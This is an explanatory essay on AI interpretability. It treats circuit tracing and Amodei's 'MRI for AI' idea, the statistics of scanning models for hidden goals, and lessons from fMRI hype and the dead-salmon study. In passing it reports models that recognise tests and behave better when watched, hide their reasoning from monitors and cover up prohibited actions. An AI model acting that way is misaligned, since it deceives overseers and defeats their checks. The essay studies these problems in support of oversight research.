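Circuit tracing produces a diagram of a stand-in for the original model, whereas an ordinary microscope forms its image with light from the specimen. It is more like testing a scale model of a ship in a tank, from which an engineer can learn a great deal about the ship as long as someone checks the results at full size. Ameisen and colleagues measured how far their stand-in can be trusted by making the same change in it and in the original. One layer later, the directions of the two effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, so readers can be more confident in a short stretch of a graph than in a long chain.

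Defenders of the metaphor can reply that real microscopes don't give a perfect view either. Most cells are nearly transparent, so biologists stain them, and a stain picks out some structures and leaves others invisible. Cutting and preserving tissue can also create shapes that weren't there in life, which biologists call artefacts and learn to recognise. Anthropic likewise says in its announcement of the work that some of the mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools, and Lindsey and colleagues begin their list of limitations with "Like any microscope".

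Ameisen and colleagues give an example of a possible artefact. For the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to …", a replacement model whose features work within single layers contained a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The version whose features work across layers reduced the seven to features in the first layer, which makes the diagram much easier to read. But in the longer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features also strengthened one another back and forth. If the original model does that too, the shorter diagram omits it.

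The reply is a good one as far as it goes, but biologists have a way of dealing with artefacts that interpretability researchers mostly lack. They can look at the same cell with a different stain or another kind of microscope, and trust what shows up each time. The nearest equivalent in circuit tracing is the experiment on the original model, which is still coarse. The researchers usually change whole groups of features at once, try the change at several layers, and use the layer with the largest effect. When Claude outputs "Sacramento" after such a change, this is strong evidence that something representing the state affects the answer, but weaker evidence for each arrow in the diagram.

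The microscope metaphor misleads most about magnification. A stronger lens shows the same cell in more detail, whereas a larger replacement model can divide the computation into different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a real "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and the features became more specific as the replacement model grew. A specific feature can also take over some of the cases that a general one would otherwise cover, so that researchers end up with a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

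Two people looking through the same microscope see the same cells, but two teams studying the same neural network may explain it differently, even when the network is small. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two teams studied the same model on the same mathematical task and produced explanations that each appeared valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. That earlier work didn't use circuit tracing, but circuit tracing leaves the labels and groups to human judgment, so two teams using it might well disagree about them. A reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site where an Anthropic researcher had posted the announcement, found the labels' accuracy scores "slightly concerning" but added that very accurate labels might not be necessary.

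The comparison fits in that microscopes show people things they weren't looking for. Anthropic's team set out to show that Claude didn't plan its rhymes, and found that it did. Simpler tools can test for planning, but only once a researcher suspects it. Lindsey and colleagues say that they want an instrument that makes as few assumptions as possible, and that the test of a microscope is the discoveries it leads to. By that standard, the discovery that Claude planned the word "rabbit" counts in their favour. The error nodes do too, in a way, since they mark where something is missing, which a badly stained slide doesn't do.

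### What others have done with it

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because they don't have its parameters. But in May 2025 Anthropic released an open-source version of the method, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski had written during a fellowship at the company. By then Anthropic had used it to study multi-step reasoning in two small models with public parameters, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The PyPI download page for the software, *circuit-tracer*, lists attribution, visualisation and intervention as separate functions, so someone can make a graph without running the intervention experiment that would test it.

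Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Several groups have now got the method to work, though this wasn't a fully independent check because Anthropic took part.

Gemma Scope 2, Google's December 2025 set of tools for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, includes features that work across layers. Google also used a training technique named after Matryoshka dolls, which Ameisen and colleagues had mentioned as a possible remedy for features that are too specific. Google says the technique helps the autoencoders detect more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. The company's language has also become bolder. In 2024 it put "microscope" in quotation marks, but it now says without them that the tools act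 as a microscope and let researchers see what models are "thinking about".

Lindsey and colleagues called their method a stepping stone. They doubted that the kind of feature it used was the best way to understand models in the long run, and they expected to publish significantly different methods later. Anthropic published one such method in 2026, natural language autoencoders, which produce a description in words instead of a graph.

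## What would an "MRI for AI" have to do?

A month after Anthropic published its work on circuits, Amodei described his goals for such work in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that researchers had been trying for years to create the equivalent of a "highly precise and accurate MRI that would fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. Later in the essay he described a more modest goal, a check-up that would probably find a wide range of faults, much as an MRI scan helps a doctor find a disease.

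Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) makes pictures of soft tissue but doesn't fully reveal how the body works. A radiologist can find a brain tumour without knowing how the patient's brain stores a memory. A check-up for AI models might likewise work without a complete understanding of them. Amodei treats full understanding and the check-up as one project, but they need different kinds of evidence. Two of the largest laboratories have since moved away from the goal of full understanding.

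### What Amodei had, and what he hoped for

Amodei listed few existing results. Researchers had found the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but only a small number of circuits, which they had to trace by hand. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several of those teams succeeded, and some found interpretability tools useful.

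He acknowledged that much was missing, and expected there to be millions of circuits. Thirty million features are 3% of the billion concepts he guessed even a small model may contain. Claude 3 Sonnet isn't a small model, so the true share would be lower if he is right. But nobody has counted the concepts, and researchers set the maximum number of features in an autoencoder before training it, so the 3% is only a rough guide.

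A check-up depends on whether researchers have found the features that would reveal a fault. Suppose a scan covers a random 3% of a model's features. If a hidden goal shows up in only one feature, the scan has a 3% chance of including that feature. If the goal leaves traces in 50 features, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. But real autoencoders don't sample features at random. They learn to rebuild typical activations, so they will probably miss features that are active only in rare circumstances, and a well-hidden goal might be active only then.

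The check-up, a "long-run aspiration", would look for tendencies to lie or seek power, ways around the model's safety rules, and general strengths and weaknesses. Amodei expected such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to release its most capable models. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would make this check-up possible within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The two dates could both be right if the 2027 goal concerns the models of that time, since the bet was about "even very advanced AI". But it will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the 2027 goal, because Amodei didn't put a number on "reliably", and showing that a method finds most problems requires a list of the problems from some other source.

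On this timeline, the scan could easily come too late, because Amodei also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He mainly wanted to bring more people and money into the field. He thought it was too early for a law that would make companies scan their models, since it wasn't clear what such a law should require.

Amodei described the scan as a future tool except in one passage, where he wrote that "the MRI of interpretability can help us develop and refine interventions" and compared steering to "zapping a precise part of someone's brain". A reader skimming that passage would think the MRI already existed. The zapping comparison also doesn't fit an MRI scanner, which only makes images.

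### The footnote to the MRI passage

Amodei describes a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and then scans again to see how the treatment is going. In a footnote to that sentence, he warns developers against doing this too often with a model.

Amodei borrows the idea of a test set from machine learning. Developers train a model on some examples and hold back others, the test set, to check whether the model has learned anything general. If they also train on the test set, a good score is no longer much evidence that it has. Amodei wants interpretability to be the test set for a model's good behaviour, so he recommends that developers be very hesitant to train a model on the output of their interpretability tools.

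Suppose a tool raises an alarm whenever a model represents something as a lie, and the developer trains the model until the alarm stops. The model may have stopped lying, or it may now represent lies in a way the tool doesn't detect. The alarm is silent in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to tell which happened.

Amodei adds that information leaks even if nobody trains on the tool directly, though more slowly. For example, a developer might train 20 versions of a model, all with a hidden goal, and release the first one that passes the scan. If the scan catches 90% of hidden goals and its misses are independent, the chance that the developer releases a model whose hidden goal the scan missed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

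Doctors seldom worry about this, because a tumour that looks smaller on the second scan has usually shrunk. A summary of Amodei's comparison that mentions only the scan and the drug omits the footnote, which is the most careful part.

### What makes a scan diagnostic

To diagnose from a scan, radiologists have to learn how much healthy people vary. Many people with no back pain have bulging spinal discs, and a radiologist who had only seen scans of people in pain might blame the disc every time.

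They also know how scans relate to disease, because researchers have compared scans with what surgeons found when they removed the lump or what pathologists found when they examined a sample of it. With enough confirmed cases, researchers can calculate how often the test is wrong. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative.

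A test can do well on both measures and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, if the disease is rare. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 1 model in 100 has a hidden goal and that a scan for hidden goals has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 10,000 models:

- 100 have a hidden goal, and the scan flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 have no hidden goal, and the scan flags 5% of them anyway, which is 495.

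The share of flagged models that really have a hidden goal is

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

A positive result still raises the probability of a hidden goal from 1% to 15%, which may well be enough to delay a release while people investigate. A clear result is also informative, since only 10 of the 9,415 models that the scan clears have a hidden goal. If a second test also flagged the model, and its errors were independent of the first test's, the probability would rise from 15% to about 77%. The second test should be of a different kind, because repeating the same scan would probably repeat the same mistake.

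The 15% figure also depends on the assumption that 1 model in 100 has a hidden goal, and nobody knows the real proportion. If half of all models had one, about 95% of the same scan's flags would be correct.

### How much of this interpretability has

Interpretability has no equivalent of the healthy range in radiology. Nobody has a large model known to be free of hidden goals, and each company has only a few large models, which it trains in different ways. Researchers would also have trouble defining a normal range because the units of measurement are unsettled. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results. A feature labelled "God" might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

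A healthy model needs some representation of lying to write a detective story or warn someone about a scam, so researchers learn very little from finding a deception feature. They learn more if the feature is active during a conversation, but only if they know how often it is active in honest ones.

The field has some confirmed cases because researchers can create them. Anthropic did this in its exercise with the planted fault, and later tested natural language autoencoders on a deliberately misaligned model, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Hospitals do something similar with "phantoms", objects with known contents that technicians use to check a scanner. But a cancer test would also have to find cancer in patients before it was approved. A fault trained into a model on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises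 by accident, or may look different inside the model.

Accidental faults are much harder to confirm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, so the company relies on tests and on observing models in use. A model may also recognise that it is in a test. OpenAI found that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings *more* in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect them to behave better when tested. Tests can evidently make a model look better or worse than it is in real use, so they are a shaky standard for checking a scan. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei concedes that there is "no way to be sure" what a model can do before many people use it.

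Researchers come closest to measuring sensitivity and specificity with a simple tool called a linear probe. To build one for lying, they can average the model's activations over many texts in which it lies, which gives a direction in the space of activations. The probe scores each new activation by how far it points in that direction, and the researchers choose a cutoff for flagging a lie. With a lower cutoff, the probe catches more lies but also raises more false alarms. If the researchers have known examples of lies and truths, they can count the missed lies and false alarms.

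These error rates hold only for lies like the ones in the examples. A lie that a researcher told the model to produce may look different inside the model from one that nobody asked for. Feature maps haven't solved this problem. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, attempts to use them for lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

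Testing a check-up for whole models would also require many models. Suppose researchers plant faults in 20 models and a scan finds 18 of them. The measured sensitivity is 90%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. To be reasonably confident that the scan wrongly flags fewer than 5% of healthy models, they would have to scan about 60 healthy models with no false alarms. They could do this with small models, but nobody has 60 of the largest models available for testing, and those models would also have to be known to be healthy.

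### What the laboratories aim for now

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction. Nanda (2025), who leads the team and is one of the field's founding figures, wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year the team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. The team now thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is still "far out of reach".

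The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features. The scores improved, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that it was unclear what a lower error meant unless it reached zero. The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on a practical task. It had predicted that a probe built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", meaning a concrete task on which success would be evidence of progress towards the final goal.

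Its example of good research was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0% in the company's usual tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical option in them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's activations associated with being tested, subtracted it, and ran the tests again. The rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the 8% doesn't measure how it would behave if it were unaware of the tests. But the result showed that the 0% was too low, which was worth knowing before the release.

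The researchers got this useful result without explaining how the model recognises tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the work applied skill with a model's internals and wasn't about understanding. It resembles a treatment more than a scan, since the researchers changed the model to see what it would do.

Nanda had already lowered his expectations in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead". On the interview's page at 80,000 Hours, which produces the podcast, Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes", which he finds simple, boring and effective. He wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. The arithmetic of the imaginary scan supports this approach, as long as the methods make different mistakes. A portfolio doesn't fit the MRI metaphor very well, because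 people imagine an MRI as a single expensive machine that gives a definitive answer.

Anthropic described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the company's interpretability team had historically worked mainly towards "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the past year, the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That window, mid-2027 to mid-2028, overlaps with Amodei's 2027 goal.

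The two laboratories give different reasons. DeepMind's team was partly disappointed with its methods, while Lindsey emphasises how urgently Anthropic now needs such tools. Developers have largely relied on reading a model's answers and its written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, and Anthropic wants to know why.

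Investigating an incident is easier than a check-up in one important way, because investigators already know that something went wrong. A check-up risks a false alarm, since the model is probably fine. Investigators can still be mistaken about the cause. Their work is closer to an autopsy than to an MRI, and doctors learned a great deal from autopsies long before they had scanners.

Monitoring a model in use is harder, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms across a large number of conversations. Suppose a company checks a million conversations a day, 100 of which contain concealed misbehaviour, using a monitor with the same invented error rates as the scan. The monitor would catch 90 of the 100 and raise about 50,000 false alarms. If its specificity were 99.99%, it would raise only about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all its alarms would be correct. Anthropic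 also wants to catch misbehaviour during training, where Amodei's footnote applies. If developers respond to each alarm by training the model until the alarm stops, they will gradually lose the independent check he wanted.

### Is full understanding still worth pursuing?

If engineers fully understood a model, they wouldn't need these statistics. Someone who knows how a lock works can tell which key will open it without trying a thousand. This is the best reason to keep "fully reveal" as a research target. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* itself says ambitious work should continue and might succeed with more time.

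Some readers of that post thought the team had conceded too much. One objected that scientists rarely know in advance what a breakthrough will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The same reader wrote of AI safety as a whole that "everyone sure seems to have given up". Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. A third, a long-standing sceptic who had left interpretability out of an earlier list of open problems in AI safety, thought the outcome was "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of worshipping geniuses.

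Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that interpretability is needed, citing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users extravagantly. OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem, and users had to report it. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, has a commercial interest in this argument. The example shows why a scan would be valuable, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build one.

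*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues more convincingly that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding even though nobody has defined it exactly. One of its proposed tests checks researchers' descriptions of when a feature should be active. They use the description alone to predict the feature's strength on new text, then put the predicted strengths into the model in place of the real ones. If the model performs as well as before, the description was good. A vague description like "something religious" would give poor predictions and make the model perform worse. Another test checks whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

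These tests are much stricter than asking whether a label looks plausible. But DeepMind's complaint about its autoencoders applies here too, because the scores won't be perfect and someone has to decide how much a middling score should count. The disagreement is over whether a partial explanation of everything is more useful than reliable answers to a few questions. For a check-up in the next few years, reliable answers to a few questions seem better.

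Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who co-wrote the essay calling for a "cellular biology" of networks, gave the ambitious side some encouragement in October 2026. As Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports, he went back to an image network with a neuron that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had often cited such neurons as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. He argued that this neuron detects pointy things, because it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann or a snail's shell. He then used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and concluded that about 70% have just one main meaning. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

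*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the debate, includes some sharp objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's 70%, because Hilton's figure is for today's largest models and Cammarata's is for the main meanings of neurons in a small, old one. Neither figure measures how many faults a check-up would find.

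Nanda's objection applies most directly to the check-up. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers could explain part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they had missed nothing. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it and a neuron for socks are both active. An auditor with a correct label for every neuron would therefore have to consider combinations too, and GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs.

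## What happened when brain scans were shown to the public?

Amodei's comparison was with medical MRI, which shows anatomy. Psychologists use functional MRI (fMRI) to study brain activity while someone looks at faces, makes a choice or tells a lie. fMRI is the closer parallel to interpretability, because in both fields researchers measure activity inside a system and try to work out what it means. During about thirty years of public attention to fMRI, newspapers reported it enthusiastically, companies sold it as a lie detector, and researchers found serious errors in the statistics behind some of the images.

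### From blood to colour

fMRI doesn't detect the firing of neurons. Active neurons use up oxygen, and about five seconds later the blood supplies more of it than they need. As Scientific American's *Five Ways Brain Scans Mislead Us* explains, blood with oxygen and blood without it have slightly different magnetic properties, and the scanner measures the difference. It takes a reading every two seconds or so for each of many small cubes of brain, called voxels. A former fMRI researcher writing in Nautilus notes that a single voxel can contain more than 500,000 neurons, which may be doing quite different things. The signal typically changes by about 1%.

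Researchers then correct for head movements, stretch each person's brain scan to match a standard template, and average neighbouring voxels to reduce noise. They have few agreed standards for these steps. Finally, they compare brain activity during two tasks, because most of the brain is always active and a reading from one task alone would mean little.

Suppose 20 volunteers look at faces and then at houses. In one voxel the signal is on average 0.5% higher for faces, and the difference varies between volunteers with a standard deviation of 1%. The researchers divide the average difference by its standard error:

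t = 0.5 / (1/√20) ≈ 2.24

Suppose a scan measures a difference between one voxel's responses to faces and to houses. If the voxel responded equally to both, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. Researchers who use a 5% cutoff will colour the voxel red, while those who use 0.1% will leave it grey. The familiar picture of a grey brain with a bright patch is therefore a map of test results, usually averaged over a group, and it may not look like the brain of anyone in the study.

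The grey areas of a brain map mislead people as much as the coloured ones. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) show a map from an attention experiment. The map has a single coloured patch, on the right side of the brain, so a reader would conclude that only the right side was involved. When they redrew the map with weaker results in fainter colours, much of the brain showed some response, and the left side looked far more like the right. They want other researchers to draw maps this way, and many standard software packages can now do it.

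### "Visual proof" in the newspapers

In *Brain Imaging* (2006), Racine, Bar-Ilan and Illes analysed 132 English-language press articles about fMRI from 1994 to 2004. They classed 79% as uncritical, and 67% did not explain how the technique works. About a third of the articles in general newspapers and magazines raised at least one scientific or ethical concern, compared with 9% in specialised science and medical publications. Racine and colleagues suggest that specialised magazines may exist partly to showcase technology.

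The same three researchers coined the term *neuro-realism* for the way journalists treated a scan as visual proof that an experience was real. A patient whose pain eased after acupuncture already had good evidence that it had eased, but a report that her brain activity had changed seemed to prove it. The scan can help explain how the relief comes about, but it adds very little evidence that she feels better, since researchers learned which brain activity goes with pain by asking people whether they were in pain.

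*Neuroscience in the Public Sphere* (O'Connor, Rees and Joffe, 2012) examined 2,931 articles about brain research published in six British daily newspapers from 2000 to 2010. One of the three main themes it identified was the brain as "biological proof". In 2008, for example, The Times reported that brain-imaging scientists had discovered that breaking up is hard because pining for a lost love can become physically addictive. Newspapers also drew conclusions that went well beyond the experiments. The Daily Telegraph used a study of people switching between tasks to argue against the idea of women "having it all". In another article, a psychiatrist who owned a chain of brain-scanning clinics proposed scanning presidential candidates to avoid electing another Hitler.

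Journalists share the blame for this with the clinic owner, who had a business to promote, and with academic scientists, who also made claims that went too far. *Responsible Reporting*, a study of Dutch newspapers, found mostly optimistic or neutral coverage of brain imaging and concluded that neuroscientists were partly to blame, although they said they wanted to prevent hype. *Mapping The Coverage Of Neuroimaging Research* (2010) found that sensational research attracted more coverage but also more criticism from other scientists.

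### The brain scan as lie detector

Robinson (2004) recounts in *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* that people were already imagining mind-reading devices at airports and in personnel offices. By then, at least one firm was using fMRI to find out what consumers "really" thought of products. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, security companies advertised lie-detecting scans to lawyers, governments, employers and insurers. The best known were two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos.

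The test had its most important hearing in a United States court in *United States v. Semrau*. Prosecutors charged Lorne Semrau, a psychologist in Tennessee, with defrauding public health insurance through his companies' bills. His defence was that he hadn't meant to cheat, and he hired Cephos's chief executive, Steven Laken, to scan him while he answered questions about the billing. One scan indicated that he was truthful about one billing practice, but a second indicated that he was lying about another. Laken blamed the second result on tiredness and repeated that test on another day, and Semrau passed.

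In 2010, the federal court in Tennessee refused to let the jury hear about the scans. Laken could cite laboratory studies with high accuracy, but the volunteers had lied because researchers told them to, and they had little to lose. Most were also much younger than Semrau, who was 63. Nobody knew the error rate for a defendant facing prison. The prosecutors hadn't known about the scans beforehand, so Semrau could have kept a bad result to himself. Laken also conceded that he couldn't tell whether any particular answer was true, only whether Semrau was truthful overall. The jury convicted Semrau on three counts, and in 2012 an appeals court upheld the decision to exclude the scans.

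One of the laboratory studies, by Kozel, Laken and colleagues (2009), shows how much accuracy can depend on the set-up. The test flagged all nine volunteers who had committed a mock crime and lied about it, but also ten of the fifteen who had committed none. Someone who reported only the first figure could truthfully say that the test caught every liar.

The judges asked about error rates under realistic conditions, and whether the person who ordered the test could discard an unwelcome result. Much the same reasoning would apply to a company that offered a scan of an AI model as evidence that the model is honest, and people can ask both questions without knowing how a scanner works.

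### Reasoning backwards from a scan

A lie-detecting scan depends on what neuroscientists call a *reverse inference*. Researchers find that a region becomes more active when people lie, then see activity in that region and conclude that someone is lying. The conclusion is reliable only if the region rarely becomes active for other reasons.

Russell Poldrack, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated in 2006 how much such an inference is worth. He used a database of published comparisons to look at Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8%). If someone thinks before the scan that there is a 50% chance that a task involves language, then seeing activity there should raise it to

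0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08) ≈ 70%

This is some evidence, but much less than most people would expect from the phrase "the language area lit up." The evidence would be even weaker for a region with a less specific role.

In November 2007 the New York Times published an opinion piece by the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni and colleagues, who had scanned undecided voters. According to Scientific American's *The Brain Is Not Modular*, the words "Democrat", "Republican" and "independent" all raised activity in the amygdala, which the researchers read as anxiety, and in a region they associated with reward. By this method the voters were both anxious about and attracted to every party, and it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the method. Three days later the newspaper printed a reply from Poldrack and 16 other neuroscientists, who explained that many mental states engage any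 one region. The amygdala, for instance, also responds to positive emotions. Poldrack told Scientific American that some such claims "sound like astrology", though he blamed the overreach and not the science.

### A dead fish and other statistical problems

The Iacoboni piece misread brain activity that may well have been real, but other researchers showed that some published activity didn't exist. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional situations. When they ran a common kind of analysis, some voxels in the fish appeared significantly more active during the photographs.

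The number of tests explains the result. If researchers test 100,000 voxels with a 5% cutoff and none has a real effect, about 5,000 will pass by chance. Bennett's team used a much stricter cutoff of 0.1%, but with roughly 8,000 voxels they should still have expected about eight to pass, and sixteen did. Statisticians call this the problem of *multiple comparisons*. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% cutoff by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0006%. The salmon's activity disappeared with standard corrections. But strict corrections also remove weak effects that are real, and researchers still disagree about how strict to be.

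Many researchers in 2009 already corrected for voxels that pass a statistical test by chance. One popular correction looks for clusters, on the reasoning that noise seldom makes many neighbouring voxels pass together. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested it on scans of people who were resting. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task, so any task activity they found had to be false. The software should have reported a false cluster in 5% of the analyses, but with some settings it did so in around 70%, largely because the software was built on the wrong assumption that the correlation in noise between voxels falls quickly with distance.

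The criticism was then exaggerated too. The paper first said that the results cast doubt on some 40,000 studies, and newspapers repeated the figure. The journal later corrected the sentence, and Nichols estimated that the problem seriously affected about 3,500 studies. Bruce Rosen, who directs an imaging centre in Massachusetts, told Nautilus that the paper was "an excellent point of statistics" but invalidated few important results.

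Another mistake made correlations look very large, whether or not there was a real effect. Edward Vul and colleagues (2009) noticed that studies of personality and emotion reported correlations with brain activity that seemed impossibly high, given how imprecise the measurements of both are. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated the correlations. More than half had first searched the brain for voxels with a high correlation and then reported the average correlation in those voxels. Suppose 16 volunteers take a personality test that has nothing to do with their brain activity. Among 100,000 voxels, about 700 will have a correlation above 0.6 by chance. The average of those 700 must also be above 0.6, and a scatterplot will appear to show a strong relationship. Researchers can avoid this mistake by using one set of data to choose the voxels and another to measure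 the correlation.

Scott Marek and colleagues (2022) then showed that many such studies had been far too small, even when the analysis was sound. They pooled data from about 50,000 people and looked for links between brain measurements and differences in traits such as cognitive ability or mental health. The typical correlation was about 0.01, and the largest they could replicate was 0.16. A typical study had about 25 participants. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to pass the usual 5% test, so any study that found a link had almost certainly overestimated it. This criticism applies to studies of differences between people. Comparing how one person's brain responds to faces and to houses is much easier, and small studies can do it well.

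Despite these problems, fMRI is still useful to surgeons, who use it to map a patient's brain before an operation. They have a specific question about one person and can check the answer in other ways. But newspapers had printed the colourful findings when they were new, and readers who saw them in 2005 were unlikely to hear about a statistical correction in 2016.

### Did the pictures persuade people?

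Commentators thought the public believed all this because brain pictures overwhelm people's judgment. Vice's *the seductive allure of neuroskepticism* points out that commentators said so before any study supported the idea, because it seemed plausible.

In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel gave 156 students short articles containing bad arguments. One said that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing math both involve the temporal lobe. Each article came with a brain image, a bar chart of the same data, or no picture, and the students rated on a four-point scale whether its reasoning made sense. They gave somewhat higher ratings to articles with a brain image. In a third experiment, 108 students read a news article claiming that brain scans can detect criminals, and those who saw a brain image agreed with the article more.

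Also in 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested words instead of pictures. Participants read descriptions of 18 psychological findings, such as people's tendency to assume that others know what they know. Each came with either a good explanation or a bad one that only restated the finding. Half of the explanations also contained a phrase about brain scans and the frontal lobe that added nothing to the logic. The 81 adults without training rated the bad explanations at about −0.7 without the neuroscience and +0.2 with it, on a scale from −3 to +3. The phrase barely changed their ratings of the good explanations. The 22 students taking a neuroscience course responded much like the untrained adults, even at the end of the course. The 48 experts did not rate the explanations higher when they included the neuroscience.

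In 2012 O'Connor and colleagues cited the two studies together as evidence that irrelevant neuroscience makes an argument more credible. The following year Robert Michael and colleagues distinguished between them. They had tried to build on the image effect and failed, so they repeated McCabe and Castel's third experiment ten times, with nearly 2,000 people in total. Combining their results with the original, they estimated that a brain image raised agreement by about 0.07 points on the four-point scale, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 0.14. They concluded that images have little or no influence. They didn't repeat the first experiment, in which each student saw articles both with and without brain images, so there might still be a small effect when people can compare the two.

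The effect of neuroscience text has replicated better than the effect of brain images. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students and again found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more appealing, while adding brain images to the text did not increase their appeal further. Irrelevant social science had a smaller effect, so the extra length of the explanations probably doesn't fully account for the result.

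The sceptics' claim about pictures spread in the same way as the claims they were complaining about. It was plausible, it came with a striking early experiment, and people kept citing it. The surviving result is also narrower than it sounds, because rating a paragraph as satisfying is very different from convicting a defendant or voting for a law. For AI, it suggests paying less attention to the glowing pictures of networks that accompany articles and more to sentences that give a technical-sounding cause without explaining anything. "The model's deception feature lit up" could be one. Separate experiments would have to test whether such wording has the same effect when the subject is a machine.

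### Dead salmon in language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies Bennett's idea to neural networks. In the paper, a "dead salmon" is an explanation that a method produces for a system known not to contain what the explanation describes. The equivalent of the fish is a network with random parameters, which has the same layers as a trained network but has learned nothing.

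Its first example uses BERT, an early language model from Google, with all its parameters randomised. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a search through its activations found many patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. This deliberately repeats Bennett's mistake, and the usual correction for running many tests would remove most or all of the correlations. But a simple probe, like the ones for detecting lies, could also tell positive reviews from negative ones more accurately than guessing, and that correction would not change this result.

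The probe succeeds because a random network still receives the text. A review containing "awful" puts different numbers into the first layer than one containing "wonderful", and random arithmetic scrambles the difference without erasing it. The comparison with the salmon is slightly inexact, because the salmon's activity was noise, while the probe finds real information about the review. A careless researcher credits the network with having worked that information out.

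The remedy is to run the same method on many randomised copies and count how many do as well as the trained model:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

With 100 randomised copies, the trained model passes the usual 5% test if no more than four of them match it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests. For film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT comfortably beat guessing, but none did reliably better than the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. The third test used a probe on a small model called Pythia-160m to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The numbers representing the words before the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the later layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random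 ones, which confirmed that the model had computed something about geography.

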